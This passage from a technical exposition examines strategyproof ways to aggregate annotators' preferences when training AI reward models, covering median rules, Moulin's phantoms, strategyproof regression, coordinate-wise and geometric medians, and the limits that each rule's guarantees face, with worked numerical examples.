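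Agreement pay also requires at least two annotators on every comparison, which InstructGPT and PRISM mostly lacked. It gives annotators only a financial reason to be truthful, so someone who wants to steer the model will still lie if they value the result more than the pay they lose.

### Giving accurate annotators more influence

Hao and Duan use influence in place of money. In their setting, a platform such as the navigation app Waze repeatedly asks workers questions such as whether a road is congested. Each worker reports a probability, and the platform takes a weighted average. Once it learns the true answer, it updates each worker's weight:

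new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error),

where α controls how quickly the weights change.

The squared error makes honesty the best policy. If a worker believes that an event has probability p but reports q, their expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p. A less careful formula can encourage exaggeration. Suppose the platform gives a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to reports within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 has an expected weight of 0.3 if they say so and 0.6 if they report 0.8.

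Hao and Duan prove that their rule is truthful for workers who want to maximise their expected weight over time. They also prove that, over T rounds with N workers, the platform's total squared error is at most 3√(T ln N/2) higher than if it had relied on the most accurate worker from the start, so the average extra error per round tends to zero. The bound is loose over realistic periods. With 40 workers and weekly updates, the bound on the average extra error is 0.57 over the first year, although someone who always answered 50% would have an error of only 0.25. Over twenty years, the bound is 0.13.

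This method suits factual questions with answers that the developer eventually learns. Preferences have no such answers, and treating the majority's view as the truth would punish honest minorities. If α is 0.1 and an annotator is certain of the opposite of the majority's view in every round, their weight falls by a tenth each time and is about 0.5% of its original value after 50 rounds. Hao and Duan show that workers can also gain weight by siding with the majority under a common alternative, which estimates the truth and the workers' reliability together from their reports.

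Even when everyone reports honestly, the method makes the panel less representative. It is designed to give the most accurate worker the largest weight and shrink the others' weights toward zero. That makes sense for traffic reports, but on a question of values, the result from a panel of 40 would reflect only one annotator's views.

The workers in this model also care about their weight for its own sake. An annotator who wants a particular outcome could report accurately for months and then use the accumulated weight to lie on the one question they care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical and change the aggregation rule instead. They use medians of the annotators' fitted weights to limit what anyone can gain by lying.

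## Choosing along one dimension with the median

A developer can remove the incentive to lie without paying anyone if the options lie on a single scale, such as the caution levels from 0 to 10, and every annotator has single-peaked preferences. Formally, this means that for an annotator with ideal level p and any levels a and b,

if a < b ≤ p or p ≤ b < a, they prefer b to a.

Utility can fall faster on one side of an annotator's ideal level than on the other, so an annotator whose ideal is 4 may dislike level 3 slightly and level 5 intensely. The guarantees below can fail for annotators whose utility has two peaks.

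### Why the median wins every majority vote

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, when voters have single-peaked preferences, the median voter's ideal option beats every other option in a majority vote. Caplin and Nalebuff note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) that this result holds only in one dimension, and they look for a counterpart in several.

To prove this, suppose the panel has an odd number k of annotators with median ideal m, and let a be any level above m. At least (k + 1)/2 annotators have ideals at or below m. Moving up from m to a takes each of them further from their ideal, so a majority prefers m. The same argument works for any level below m. No other level can win every vote, because it would lose to m.

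On the panel with ideals 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, level 4 therefore beats the average of 5 by three votes to two. The theorem also rules out Condorcet cycles, as long as nobody is indifferent between two options. Suppose majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. If we delete all the other options, preferences over these three are still single-peaked, so one of them must beat both others. This contradicts the cycle, in which each option loses once.

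### What each of five annotators can gain by lying

The table shows how far each annotator could move the result if the other four reported honestly.

| Annotator's ideal | Best report under averaging | Average after that report | Levels they can reach under the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4.6 | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.4 | 4 to 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.2 | 3 to 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 5.8 | 3 to 4 |
| 10 | 10 (honest) | 5 | 3 to 4 |

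Four of the five annotators can bring the average closer to their ideal by exaggerating, but none can bring the median closer by misreporting. It is 4 when everyone reports honestly, and the annotator with ideal 6 can only lower it, while the one with ideal 2 can only raise it.

The same reasoning applies whatever the others report. Someone whose ideal is above the median changes nothing by reporting a higher number, and can only move the median further from their ideal by reporting a number below it. Groups can't gain by misreporting either. To raise the median from 4, at least one person with an ideal of 4 or less has to report a higher level, and that person would be worse off.

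With an even number of annotators, the usual median is the average of the two middle reports, which is not strategyproof. If the annotators' ideals are 2, 3, 4 and 6, truthful reports give 3.5, but the annotator with ideal 4 can report 5 and get 4. The developer has to decide in advance whether to use the lower or the upper of the two middle reports.

The developer can find an annotator's ideal level through comparisons instead of asking for a number. With eleven levels, four comparisons between neighbouring levels are enough if each is chosen to halve the remaining range. But Bradley-Terry choices are noisiest when two options have similar utility, as neighbouring levels often do, so the developer may need to repeat the comparisons or ask for the ideal directly.

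### Moulin's phantoms

Taking the lowest report is also strategyproof, and so is ignoring the panel and always choosing 5. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) showed that all these rules have the same form. Suppose a rule uses only the annotators' ideal points, treats all annotators alike, and is strategyproof for every possible set of single-peaked preferences. With k annotators, it must return

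median(x₁, …, x_k, a₀, …, a_k),

where the x's are the reports and the a's are k + 1 levels fixed in advance. Economists call these fixed levels phantoms. If the result must also stay between the lowest and highest reports, one phantom sits at each end of the scale. These two cancel out, which leaves k − 1.

Any rule of this form is strategyproof, because a phantom acts like an annotator who always gives the same report, and the median is strategyproof whatever the others report. It is harder to show that no other rules qualify. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) give a helpful argument in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*. Suppose the outcome is t, and an annotator who reported r, below t, changes the report to 0. If the outcome fell, someone with ideal r who greatly disliked excess caution would gain by reporting 0. If it rose, someone with ideal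 0 would gain by reporting r. So the outcome must stay at t. By the same argument, we can change any report above t to 10 without changing the outcome.

The rule's outputs when every report is either 0 or 10 therefore determine its outputs for all other reports. Because the rule treats annotators alike, its output in these cases depends only on how many annotators report 10. That number ranges from 0 to k, and the k + 1 corresponding outputs are the phantoms.

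For five annotators and a result within the range of their reports, the developer has four phantoms to place:

| Positions of the phantoms | What the rule does | Result for 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | takes the ordinary median | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | takes the lowest report | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | chooses 5 unless all reports lie on one side of it | 5 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | takes the median with evenly spread phantoms | 4 |

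Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013) show in *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* that also asking people how strongly they feel doesn't help the developer in their model, which has linear utilities and no payments or lotteries. Even with this information, every strategyproof rule that treats annotators alike and never picks an option everyone likes less than another is a median with k − 1 phantoms. The annotator with a dangerous drug allergy gets no more influence than anyone else, because others could claim an allergy too.

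### Using phantoms to represent unseen users

The developer can still use phantoms to account for what it knows about users in general. In the earlier allergy example, 30% of users gain 1 from a warning and the other 70% lose 0.2, so the warning raises average utility if more than a sixth of users need it. Gershkov and colleagues explain that, with two options, an option with m phantoms wins if at least k − m of the k annotators favour it. With 41 annotators, the developer can place 34 phantoms on the warning and 6 on the brief answer, so the warning needs only seven votes. If annotators vote for the option they prefer, a random panel chooses the warning 98% of the time, while an ordinary majority vote would usually reject it. The developer must know the typical gain and loss beforehand, but no annotator can benefit by lying about theirs.

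On a longer scale, phantoms can represent a prior, which is the developer's belief about users before it sees the panel's reports. Suppose logs from an earlier product suggest that most users want a level near 7. The developer can place some of the four phantoms at 7 and split the rest between the two ends. The last column below shows what happens if the logs are misleading and 80% of users want less than 7.

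| Phantoms at 7 | Result for 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | Annotators below 7 needed to bring the result below 7 | Chance that a random panel of five does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 94% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 74% |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 33% |

If the prior is right and 7 is the population's median, placing four phantoms at 7 keeps the result there in 94% of panels. This is much better than using the median of five random people, which is often far from the population's. But the same phantoms make it hard for a panel to correct a mistaken prior, so a developer with more annotators should not increase the number of phantoms at 7 in proportion. With 41 annotators and all 40 phantoms at 7, every annotator would have to want less than 7 to lower the result. Even when 80% of users want less, the chance of this is about one in ten thousand. With only four of the 40 phantoms at 7, 23 such annotators are enough, and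 a random panel almost always has that many.

The developer must fix the phantoms before seeing any reports. If it moved them afterwards to suit the panel, annotators could influence the phantoms' positions, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### What the median estimates

A rule that is impossible to manipulate can still choose the wrong level. If each user's loss is the distance between the system's level and their ideal, the population's median ideal is the best choice. Raising the level slightly hurts each user whose ideal is below it and helps each user whose ideal is above it by the same amount, so the average loss is lowest when the two groups are equal in size.

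If each user's loss is the squared distance, the average loss at level t is

E[(x − t)²] = Var(x) + (t − μ)²,

where x is a random user's ideal and μ is the mean ideal. The best level is then μ, and using the median costs an extra (median − μ)².

For the panel of five, the total distance is 11 from the median, level 4, and 12 from the mean, level 5, so the median is better. If the distances are squared, the mean is better, with a total of 40 against 45. Squaring implies that someone four steps from their ideal is four times as badly off as someone two steps away. That may be reasonable for medical caution, where a small mismatch is a nuisance but a large one could be dangerous.

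When users' ideals are distributed symmetrically, the median and mean coincide, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them. In a skewed population they differ, and a larger panel doesn't remove the difference. Suppose 60% of users want level 2 and 40% want level 10. The mean is 5.2, but the median of a large panel will almost certainly be 2.

### Truthful estimates of the population's mean

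Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) ask in *Truthful Univariate Estimators* how well a strategyproof rule can estimate a population's mean. In their model, n people are drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and each wants the estimate to be as close as possible to their own value. The developer wants to minimise the mean squared error, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the population's mean. By Moulin's theorem, the developer can choose only where to put the phantoms.

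For a normal distribution with variance σ², the average of n honest reports has a mean squared error of σ²/n, and the median has a mean squared error of about (π/2) × σ²/n. A developer who uses the median therefore needs about 157 annotators to match the accuracy of the average of 100 honest reports. This is a modest increase, given that the median removes the incentive to lie.

For symmetric distributions and a panel with an even number of annotators, the developer can do slightly better than the median without knowing anything about the population, by placing one phantom anywhere on the scale and splitting the rest evenly between the ends. If six annotators report 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10 and the phantom is at 5, the result is 5. A phantom at 1 would give the lower middle report, 4, and a phantom at 9 would give the upper one, 6.

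This never increases the expected squared error. Suppose the true mean is at or above the phantom. Whenever the rule's result differs from the lower middle report, it is above that report but no higher than the phantom, so it is closer to the mean. If the true mean is below the phantom, the same argument applies to the upper middle report. The two middle reports have equal expected squared error by symmetry, so the rule is at least as good as either. The improvement shrinks as the panel grows, because the two middle reports are usually close together in a large panel.

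Placing several phantoms at a guess doesn't have the same guarantee. It reduces the error if the guess is close to the true mean but increases it if the guess is far away.

Skewed distributions leave much more room for improvement. Here Caragiannis and colleagues assume that all values lie between known limits, let the panel grow without bound and look at the worst possible population. On the scale from 0 to 10, let F(t) be the share of users with ideals at or below t, and G(t) the share of phantoms there. In a large panel with nearly as many phantoms as annotators, the median of the combined list is the level t where

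F(t) + G(t) = 1.

The share of users above t is therefore G(t). In the worst case, these users all want 10 and everyone else wants exactly t, so the mean exceeds the result by (10 − t) × G(t). In the opposite worst case, the users above t want exactly t and everyone else wants 0, so the mean is below the result by t × (1 − G(t)).

The ordinary median has half its phantoms at each end, so G(t) is 1/2 everywhere in between and the error can approach 5 steps. For example, if 51% of users want 0 and 49% want 10, the median is 0 and the mean is 4.9. With evenly spread phantoms, G(t) = t/10, and the error is at most t(10 − t)/10, which peaks at 2.5 steps. No other placement has a better worst case, because either G(t) or 1 − G(t) is at least one half at t = 5, which makes an error of 2.5 possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, squaring these limits gives the squared errors that Caragiannis and colleagues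 report, 1/4 for the median and 1/16 for the best strategyproof rules.

In the population where 60% of users want 2 and 40% want 10, a large panel gives these results:

| Rule | Level chosen | Average distance from users' ideals | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| Evenly spread phantoms | 4 | 3.6 | 16.8 |
| Honest average | 5.2 | 3.84 | 15.4 |

Evenly spread phantoms get most of the benefit of the mean when loss is squared, and add little error when it isn't. They are a sensible default for a developer who suspects that preferences are skewed but doesn't know in which direction. Caragiannis and colleagues also compared the two rules on bell-shaped populations cut off at the ends of the scale. Evenly spread phantoms had lower error for most combinations of mean and standard deviation, and did best when users' ideals were widely spread. The median can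 be more accurate when ideals cluster tightly. Jennings and colleagues prove that evenly spread phantoms give the only strategyproof rule that is proportional, meaning that if 30% of the panel report 10 and the rest report 0, the result is 3.

With evenly spread phantoms, this rule gives the same outcome that averaging reaches when annotators exaggerate. When the panel of five exaggerated, the average settled at 4. Evenly spread phantoms also give 4, but from honest reports. In general, if everyone above the outcome t reports 10 and everyone below it reports 0, the average is 10 times the share of people above t. The outcome with evenly spread phantoms satisfies the same equation. Because the reports are honest, the developer also gets an accurate record of what annotators want.

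### Fitting a function when each annotator judges one prompt

The right level of caution depends on the question, so a developer may want to fit a function f that gives a level for every prompt. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) study this problem in *Incentive compatible regression learning*. One of their examples is similar to annotation. Search companies hire people to score web pages for a given query, and someone who loves animals might give a car maker's website an unfairly low score for "Jaguar". They also cite Caro and colleagues' work on the clothing chain Zara, which offers a real case of people misreporting to influence a fitted function. Zara fed its managers' stock requests into a regression model, and managers who expected a shortage often asked for more than they needed.

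In the simplest version, each annotator i cares about only one prompt x_i and reports an ideal level y_i for it. The developer picks the function that minimises the total absolute error,

Σ |y_i − f(x_i)|,

and breaks ties in favour of the function with the smallest norm, a measure of its overall size. The candidate functions must form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. Dekel and colleagues prove that no group of annotators can then misreport in a way that helps one of them without hurting another. If f has to be constant, this method reduces to the median.

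The method works because an annotator can't move the result further by exaggerating. Suppose an annotator wants a higher level than f gives for their prompt and reports an even higher one. The error rises by the same amount for f and for every candidate close to it, so f still does at least as well as those candidates. Because the set of candidates is convex, f then does at least as well as every other candidate too.

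Squared error lacks this property. If two annotators want levels 2 and 0 and f is constant, least squares gives 1, and the first annotator can report 4 to get 2. Dekel and colleagues prove a similar failure for every convex loss whose slope grows without limit, unless the candidates are flexible enough to satisfy everyone at once. The logistic loss used in Bradley-Terry fitting has a bounded slope, so this theorem doesn't apply. But annotators can still manipulate pooled reward models, as the earlier Borda count example showed.

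*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) shows that the method remains safe against groups when the developer gives annotators different weights and adds a convex penalty on f, provided the weights don't depend on the reports. The developer can therefore use weights to correct for an unbalanced panel. If the annotator with ideal 10 is the only older person on the panel of five and gets a weight of 3, the weighted median is 6 instead of 4. A phantom at level a is equivalent to a penalty of |f − a|, so in one dimension phantoms are a form of regularisation, the standard technique for stopping a model from fitting a small sample too closely.

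Chen and colleagues also describe a different family of rules. To fit a straight line, the developer divides annotators into two groups according to their prompts, such as those who judged mild questions and those who judged serious ones. It then picks the line that passes through the middle of both groups, so that the median gap between report and line is zero in each. Suppose three annotators judge questions of severity 1, 2 and 3 and want levels 2, 5 and 1, while three others judge questions of severity 4, 5 and 6 and want levels 5, 9 and 3. The line is

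level = severity + 1.

The line passes through one annotator in each group, with one above it and one below. The annotator at severity 2 wants level 5 but gets 3. Reporting 10 wouldn't change the line, and reporting 0 would lower its value at severity 2 from 3 to 0.

The proof that groups can't gain relies on the fact that two different lines cross at most once. If a group of annotators changes the line, the new line must lie entirely above or entirely below the old one across at least one of the two sets of prompts. Suppose it lies above. For the median gap in that set to be zero again, someone at or below the old line must have reported a higher level. That person wanted a level no higher than the old line gave, and the new line gives them a higher one.

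With d features instead of one, the developer needs d + 1 groups, and the prompts' features alone must be enough to separate any of them from the others. Chen and colleagues don't know whether such groups can always include a reasonable share of the annotators when there are two or more features. If most annotators fall outside the groups, the rule wastes most of the panel.

Under any strategyproof regression rule, the level at an annotator's own prompt has the form

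median(y_i, l_i, h_i),

where the other annotators' reports determine the limits l_i and h_i. For the median of the five-person panel, these limits are the ranges in the last column of the earlier table. Chen and colleagues use this form to prove a lower bound on the cost of strategyproofness. With four or more annotators, there are sets of prompts for which any strategyproof rule can have at least twice the squared error of least squares. So a developer who cares about squared loss can't get arbitrarily close to the best fit without giving someone a reason to lie.

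### When annotators care about many prompts

Real annotators usually label many prompts, and if they care about all of them, absolute-error fitting is no longer strategyproof. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which f must be constant and two annotators label the same number of prompts, three each. Annotator 1's honest labels are 1, 1 and 0, and annotator 2's are 0, 0 and 1. Any constant between 0 and 1 has the same total error, and the tie-breaking rule picks 0, which gives annotator 1 an average error of 2/3. If annotator 1 changes their third label, the only one that goes against their overall preference, to 1, the result becomes 1 and their average error against their honest labels falls to 1/3.

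Dekel and colleagues propose making this change for the annotators. The developer fits a function to each person's labels separately, replaces the labels with that function's values, and then fits one function to everyone's new labels. For constant functions, this means taking each annotator's median and then the median of those medians. Annotator 1's median is 1 whether or not they lie, so lying no longer helps.

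Taking the median of the annotators' medians can produce up to three times the lowest possible total error. Suppose just over half of the annotators want level 10 on just over half of their prompts and level 0 on the rest, while the other annotators want 0 on everything. The median of medians is 10, although about three quarters of the labels are 0. The average error is about 7.5, compared with about 2.5 at level 0. The ratio can't exceed three, because at least a quarter of the labels are always at or below the result and at least a quarter are at or above it. No strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a lower ratio, even with only two annotators.

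The two-step method also works for functions with a single slope and no intercept, but it fails for ordinary straight lines. In one example, an annotator reduces their average error from 5/8 to 1/2 by changing one label. Dekel and colleagues conjecture that with two or more weights and at least three labels per person, the only strategyproof rules that can produce every function are dictatorships, in which one annotator decides everything. They didn't prove this, but it is discouraging for reward models, which usually have many weights and many labels from each annotator.

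### From labelled prompts to all prompts

Annotators also care about prompts they don't label. Dekel and colleagues model this by giving each annotator their own distribution over prompts, and the developer draws the prompts they label from it. Suppose that, for every candidate function, an annotator's average error on their labelled prompts is within ε/2 of their average error on all prompts. If a rule is strategyproof on the labelled prompts, lying can't reduce the annotator's error on those prompts. Lying can therefore reduce their error on all prompts by at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the rule is ε-strategyproof.

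This requires on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² labels per annotator, where δ is the chance of an unlucky sample. Suppose the developer is choosing among eleven finished reward models, with errors between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, it needs about 1,220 labels from one annotator to be 95% sure that the annotator can gain at most 0.1 by lying. To be 95% sure of this for all 40 members of a panel at once, it needs about 1,960 labels from each.

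The developer's fit carries over to new prompts in the same way, with an extra error of at most ε, but only for the annotators who supplied the labels.

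## Medians of reward parameters in several dimensions

A reward model usually has many parameters, so a developer who wants the protection of a median has to extend it to several dimensions. The simplest extension is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of the annotators' values separately for each parameter. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it in a training method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates).

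Rewards are again weighted sums of an answer's d features, such as how many warnings it contains and how much detail it gives. If θ_i is annotator i's vector of weights, their average utility from a system depends only on the system's average features z:

u_i = θ_i1 × z_1 + … + θ_id × z_d.

These weights aren't ideal points like the levels on the caution scale. An annotator with a weight of 2 on warnings always wants more of them, and wants them twice as much as someone with a weight of 1. Suppose five annotators have these weights:

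| Annotator | Weight on warnings | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 |
| D | −1 | 1.5 |
| E | −3 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | −0.1 | 0.74 |

If each average feature can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the best system for the median weights has as many warnings and as much detail as possible, z = (1, 1). The average weight on warnings is slightly negative, because D and E dislike warnings more strongly than the other three like them. The system with the highest average utility is therefore (−1, 1). Its average is 0.84, compared with 0.64 for (1, 1).

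### From labels to a system

The developer doesn't see these weights, only n labels from each annotator. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each annotator's labels.
2. Draw a confidence set around each fit that very probably contains the annotator's true weights. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where the annotator's comparisons varied a lot and wide where they varied little. Its size is proportional to √((d + ln(k/δ))/n), where δ is the chance of error the developer accepts.
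3. Pick one weight vector from every annotator's set and take the coordinate-wise median. Doing this for all possible picks gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each system by its lowest utility under any plausible median, and choose the system with the highest score.

To illustrate the last step, suppose every weight in the table is uncertain by 0.6 in either direction. The median weight on warnings could then be anything from −0.1 to 1.1, and the median weight on detail anything from 0.4 to 1.6. More detail is better under every plausible median, so the method still chooses the maximum. More warnings could be good or bad, so it sets the average for warnings to 0. Being pessimistic here means staying neutral on any feature whose median weight could be positive or negative given the labels.

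The neutral level of a feature depends on where the developer sets zero. Adding a constant to every answer's features doesn't change any of the annotators' choices, but it can change which system has the best worst case. One sensible option is to measure features relative to the starting model, so that the method leaves a feature unchanged when the evidence is unclear.

### What an annotator can gain by lying

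If the developer knew every reported weight exactly, and the attainable averages filled a box as they do here, the method would be strategyproof. Uncertainty about the weights can let an annotator gain by misreporting. In the example, C likes warnings slightly and gets a neutral system. If C labels as though their weight were 2 instead of 0.5, the plausible medians for warnings run from 0.4 to 1.6. The method then chooses as many warnings as possible, and C gains 0.5.

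Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from a lie is at most

constant × κ_i × √((d + ln(k/δ))/n).

The gain shrinks as each annotator provides more labels, and halving the bound takes four times as many labels from each person. The number of annotators has little effect on the bound because it appears only inside a logarithm. Under averaging, by contrast, adding annotators reduces what one person can gain.

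The coverage factor κ_i measures how well annotator i's comparisons tested every feature that a system might change. If the differences between the answers in each pair are uncorrelated across features and have an average square of v_j on feature j, then

κ_i² = the largest possible value of z_1²/v_1 + … + z_d²/v_d.

With two features and v = (1, 1), κ_i is 1.4. If the paired answers rarely differ in their level of detail, so that v = (1, 0.01), κ_i rises to 10, and the same guarantee requires about 50 times as many labels. κ_i depends on the pairs annotators see and not on how they label them, so annotators can't influence it, but the developer can lower it by choosing pairs that differ in every feature.

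Ordinary guarantees for learning from comparisons need good coverage only of the best system. Strategyproofness is more demanding because honest reporting must be in each annotator's interest whatever the others report, and their reports could lead to almost any system. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that covering the system that results from honest reports is enough if honesty only has to be an equilibrium.

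The constant also includes a factor of 2 + e^R + e^(−R), where R is the largest reward an answer can have. This factor is about 5 for R = 1 and 150 for R = 5. When R is large, choices can be almost deterministic, so they give little information about strength of preference and the weights are hard to estimate.

### What the panel loses

Their other main theorem concerns the panel's average utility. If everyone labels honestly, the loss compared with the best system is, with high probability, at most of the order

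√(d × ln(k/δ)/k) + k × √((d + ln(k/δ))/n) × (coverage of the best system).

The √(d/k) part comes from using a median instead of an average, and it falls as the panel grows. The k√(d/n) part comes from estimating weights from a limited number of labels.

With 100 features and 20 annotators, √(d/k) is about 2.2, even without the logarithm. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, no system can lose more than 1, so a bound of this size is uninformative. The unspecified constant depends on how widely annotators' weights vary, and a panel whose members nearly agree would do much better than the formula suggests. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee to a developer with a small panel and many features.

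The next table shows what it would take to bring each part down to 0.1, setting the constants, logarithms and coverage factors aside.

| Features | Annotators needed | Labels from each | Labels from each without the factor k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 million | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 27 million | 300 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 trillion | 10,000 |

The factor k makes the label counts absurdly large, and it probably comes from the proof, not the method. The proof replaces the annotators' true weights with their estimates one person at a time and adds up all k errors. But if every estimate of a given weight is off by at most e, the median of those estimates is also off by at most e, however many annotators there are. The factor remains in the bound even when all annotators have identical preferences, although extra annotators should not increase the loss in that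 case. No method can get below a loss of order √(d/n) in the worst case, so a bound without the factor k would be close to the best possible.

If the panel is a random sample of users, its average weights differ from the population's by an amount also of order √(d/k), so the same overall rate holds for unseen users.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the bound still holds when annotators are somewhat dishonest. They argue that a sensible annotator may exaggerate a weight's size but never reverses its sign, and that exaggeration can only help welfare, because it makes the correct sign clearer. The argument fails when the median and the average have opposite signs. C's exaggeration moved the system from neutral to maximum warnings, and the panel's average utility fell from 0.74 to 0.64.

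### When the median approaches the average

The √(d/k) part relies on a lemma that the coordinate-wise median of the weights approaches their average as the panel grows. The lemma is stated for any sub-Gaussian distribution, one whose tails thin out at least as fast as a normal curve's. Every distribution with a limited range qualifies, so the condition seems mild.

For the panel's median to exceed the population's mean by t, at least half the annotators must lie that far above the mean. This is unlikely in a large panel if the share of the population that far out is well below one half. Thin tails alone are not enough for the proof, because they ensure that this share is small when t is large, but for small t it can exceed one half.

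The allergy example illustrates this. Let the feature be whether the answer includes a warning, from 0 to 1. Its weight is −0.2 for 70% of users and 1 for the other 30%. The mean weight is 0.16, but the median of a large panel is almost certainly −0.2, so the gap settles at 0.36 as the panel grows. The method therefore still omits the warning and loses an average of 0.16 per user, as the pooled reward model did.

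The lemma does hold if, for every feature, the population's median weight equals its mean and enough people have weights close to that value. A normal distribution meets both conditions. If each weight has standard deviation σ, the typical distance between the panel's median vector and its average vector is then about 0.76σ√(d/k), which confirms the rate in the theorem. The second condition is needed because a population split evenly between weights of −1 and 1 has a mean of 0, while the median of an odd panel is always −1 or 1. That error is nearly harmless, since changing the amount of a feature barely affects welfare when its average weight is close to zero.

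So Kleine Buening and colleagues need to restrict the population when they claim, in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, that the method converges to the optimal policy as labelers and samples increase. When the attainable averages fill a box, skewed preferences matter only for features on which the median and the mean have opposite signs. A developer could look for such features by comparing the median and mean of the fitted weights, but annotators who know about the check would have a reason to exaggerate again.

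### Why the attainable averages must fill a box

Both theorems assume that the average features the developer can achieve form a box, meaning that each feature can take any value in its range regardless of the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues add this assumption because, without some restriction, every strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare.

When the feasible set is a box, each feature can vary independently within its range. The best system for a given median vector then sets each feature to the top of its range if the median weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. With exact weights, the method is therefore a majority vote on each feature, and exaggerating a weight can't change the result, as with the median on a single scale. An annotator's reported weight on warnings has no effect on detail, so they can't give up ground on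 one to gain on the other.

Suppose instead that the attainable averages form a disc of radius 1, so that more of one feature eventually means less of the other. The best system for weights m is then the point on the disc's edge in the direction of m, so it depends on the ratio between the weights as well as their signs.

Take three annotators, two of whom report weights of (0, 3) and (2, 4). The third one's true weights are (1, 1).

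| | Honest report (1, 1) | False report (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Median weights | (1, 3) | (2, 3) |
| System chosen | (0.32, 0.95) | (0.55, 0.83) |
| Third annotator's utility | 1.26 | 1.39 |
| Total utility of the other two | 7.27 | 6.93 |

The third annotator values both features equally and thinks the median gives too much weight to the second. They can't lower the median's second weight, because their report is already below it, but they can partly restore the balance by overstating their first weight. If the attainable averages filled the square from −1 to 1 on each feature, the honest and inflated reports would both lead to (1, 1) and a utility of 2, so lying would gain nothing.

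Real systems probably resemble the disc more than the box. An answer of limited length can't have the most warnings, the most detail and the plainest wording at once. A strong KL penalty has a similar effect, because keeping the trained model close to the original confines its average features to roughly an ellipsoid around their starting values.

### Voting on queries instead of features

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives the shape of the attainable set for a system that faces many queries with two possible answers each. Favouring one answer to a query over the other moves the average features along a line. Adding up these movements across queries gives a zonotope, a many-sided shape whose opposite sides are parallel. The zonotope is a box aligned with the feature axes only if the two answers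 to every query differ in a single feature. For example, queries whose answers differ by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) produce a hexagon.

Voting on each query separately restores strategyproofness. An annotator's weights determine which answer they favour, and the answer with the majority of votes wins. Each query contributes separately to utility, so misreporting can only turn an annotator's vote against the answer they prefer.

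The three annotators from the disc show how this differs from a coordinate-wise median. Suppose one answer scores 1 higher than another on the first feature and 0.4 lower on the second. Its advantage is −1.2 for the annotator with weights (0, 3), 0.4 for the one with (2, 4) and 0.6 for the one with (1, 1), so it wins the vote two to one. Under the median weights (1, 3), its advantage is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it loses. Here the third annotator has a reason to lie under the median but not under the vote. The vote isn't better for welfare, though, because the outvoted annotator loses more than the other two gain together, making the average advantage −0.07.

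The developer can compute annotators' votes from their weights, so annotators don't have to judge each query themselves. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single weight vector can give each user the same average utility as the vote does, or come arbitrarily close, even if it answers some queries differently. But they assume the developer knows both the annotators' weights and the queries users will ask. If the weights were estimated from a few noisy labels, some computed votes would be wrong.

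### The geometric median

The geometric median of the annotators' weight vectors is the point z that minimises the total straight-line distance

‖z − θ_1‖ + … + ‖z − θ_k‖.

On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In more dimensions, we can picture each annotator pulling the point towards their own vector with equal force at any distance, until the forces balance. An annotator who reports a vector further out in the same direction doesn't pull any harder.

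*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2021) shows that annotators who make up less than half of the panel can't move the geometric median wherever they like, even if they collude, whereas a single annotator can move the mean anywhere. The geometric median is also always a weighted average of the reports. If three annotators report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it gives each feature a weight of 1/3, but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which would make the reward model score all answers equally.

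Annotators can still manipulate the geometric median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that each annotator wants the result to be as close as possible to their own vector. Suppose one annotator is at (0, 0), another is so far to the right that they always pull straight right, and a third wants (0, 1.73). If all three report honestly, the result is about (0.5, 0.87), which is 1 away from what the third annotator wants. By reporting (0.25, 2.17) instead, the third annotator changes the direction of their pull at that point, which moves the result to (0.75, 1.30) and cuts the distance to 0.87.

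In general, a lie can reduce the distance between the median and the liar's target by an arbitrarily large factor. El-Mhamdi and colleagues get large factors by placing the other reports almost on a line and the target in a very precise position. They also prove a limit for large panels whose members' reports come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions. For these panels, the distance under honest reporting is at most about 1 + s times the distance after the best lie, where s measures how unevenly the total distance to the reports curves in different directions around the median. If the curvature is equal in all directions, s is zero. If it is 4 times greater in one direction than in another, s is at least 0.25, and if it is 100 times greater, s is at least 4.

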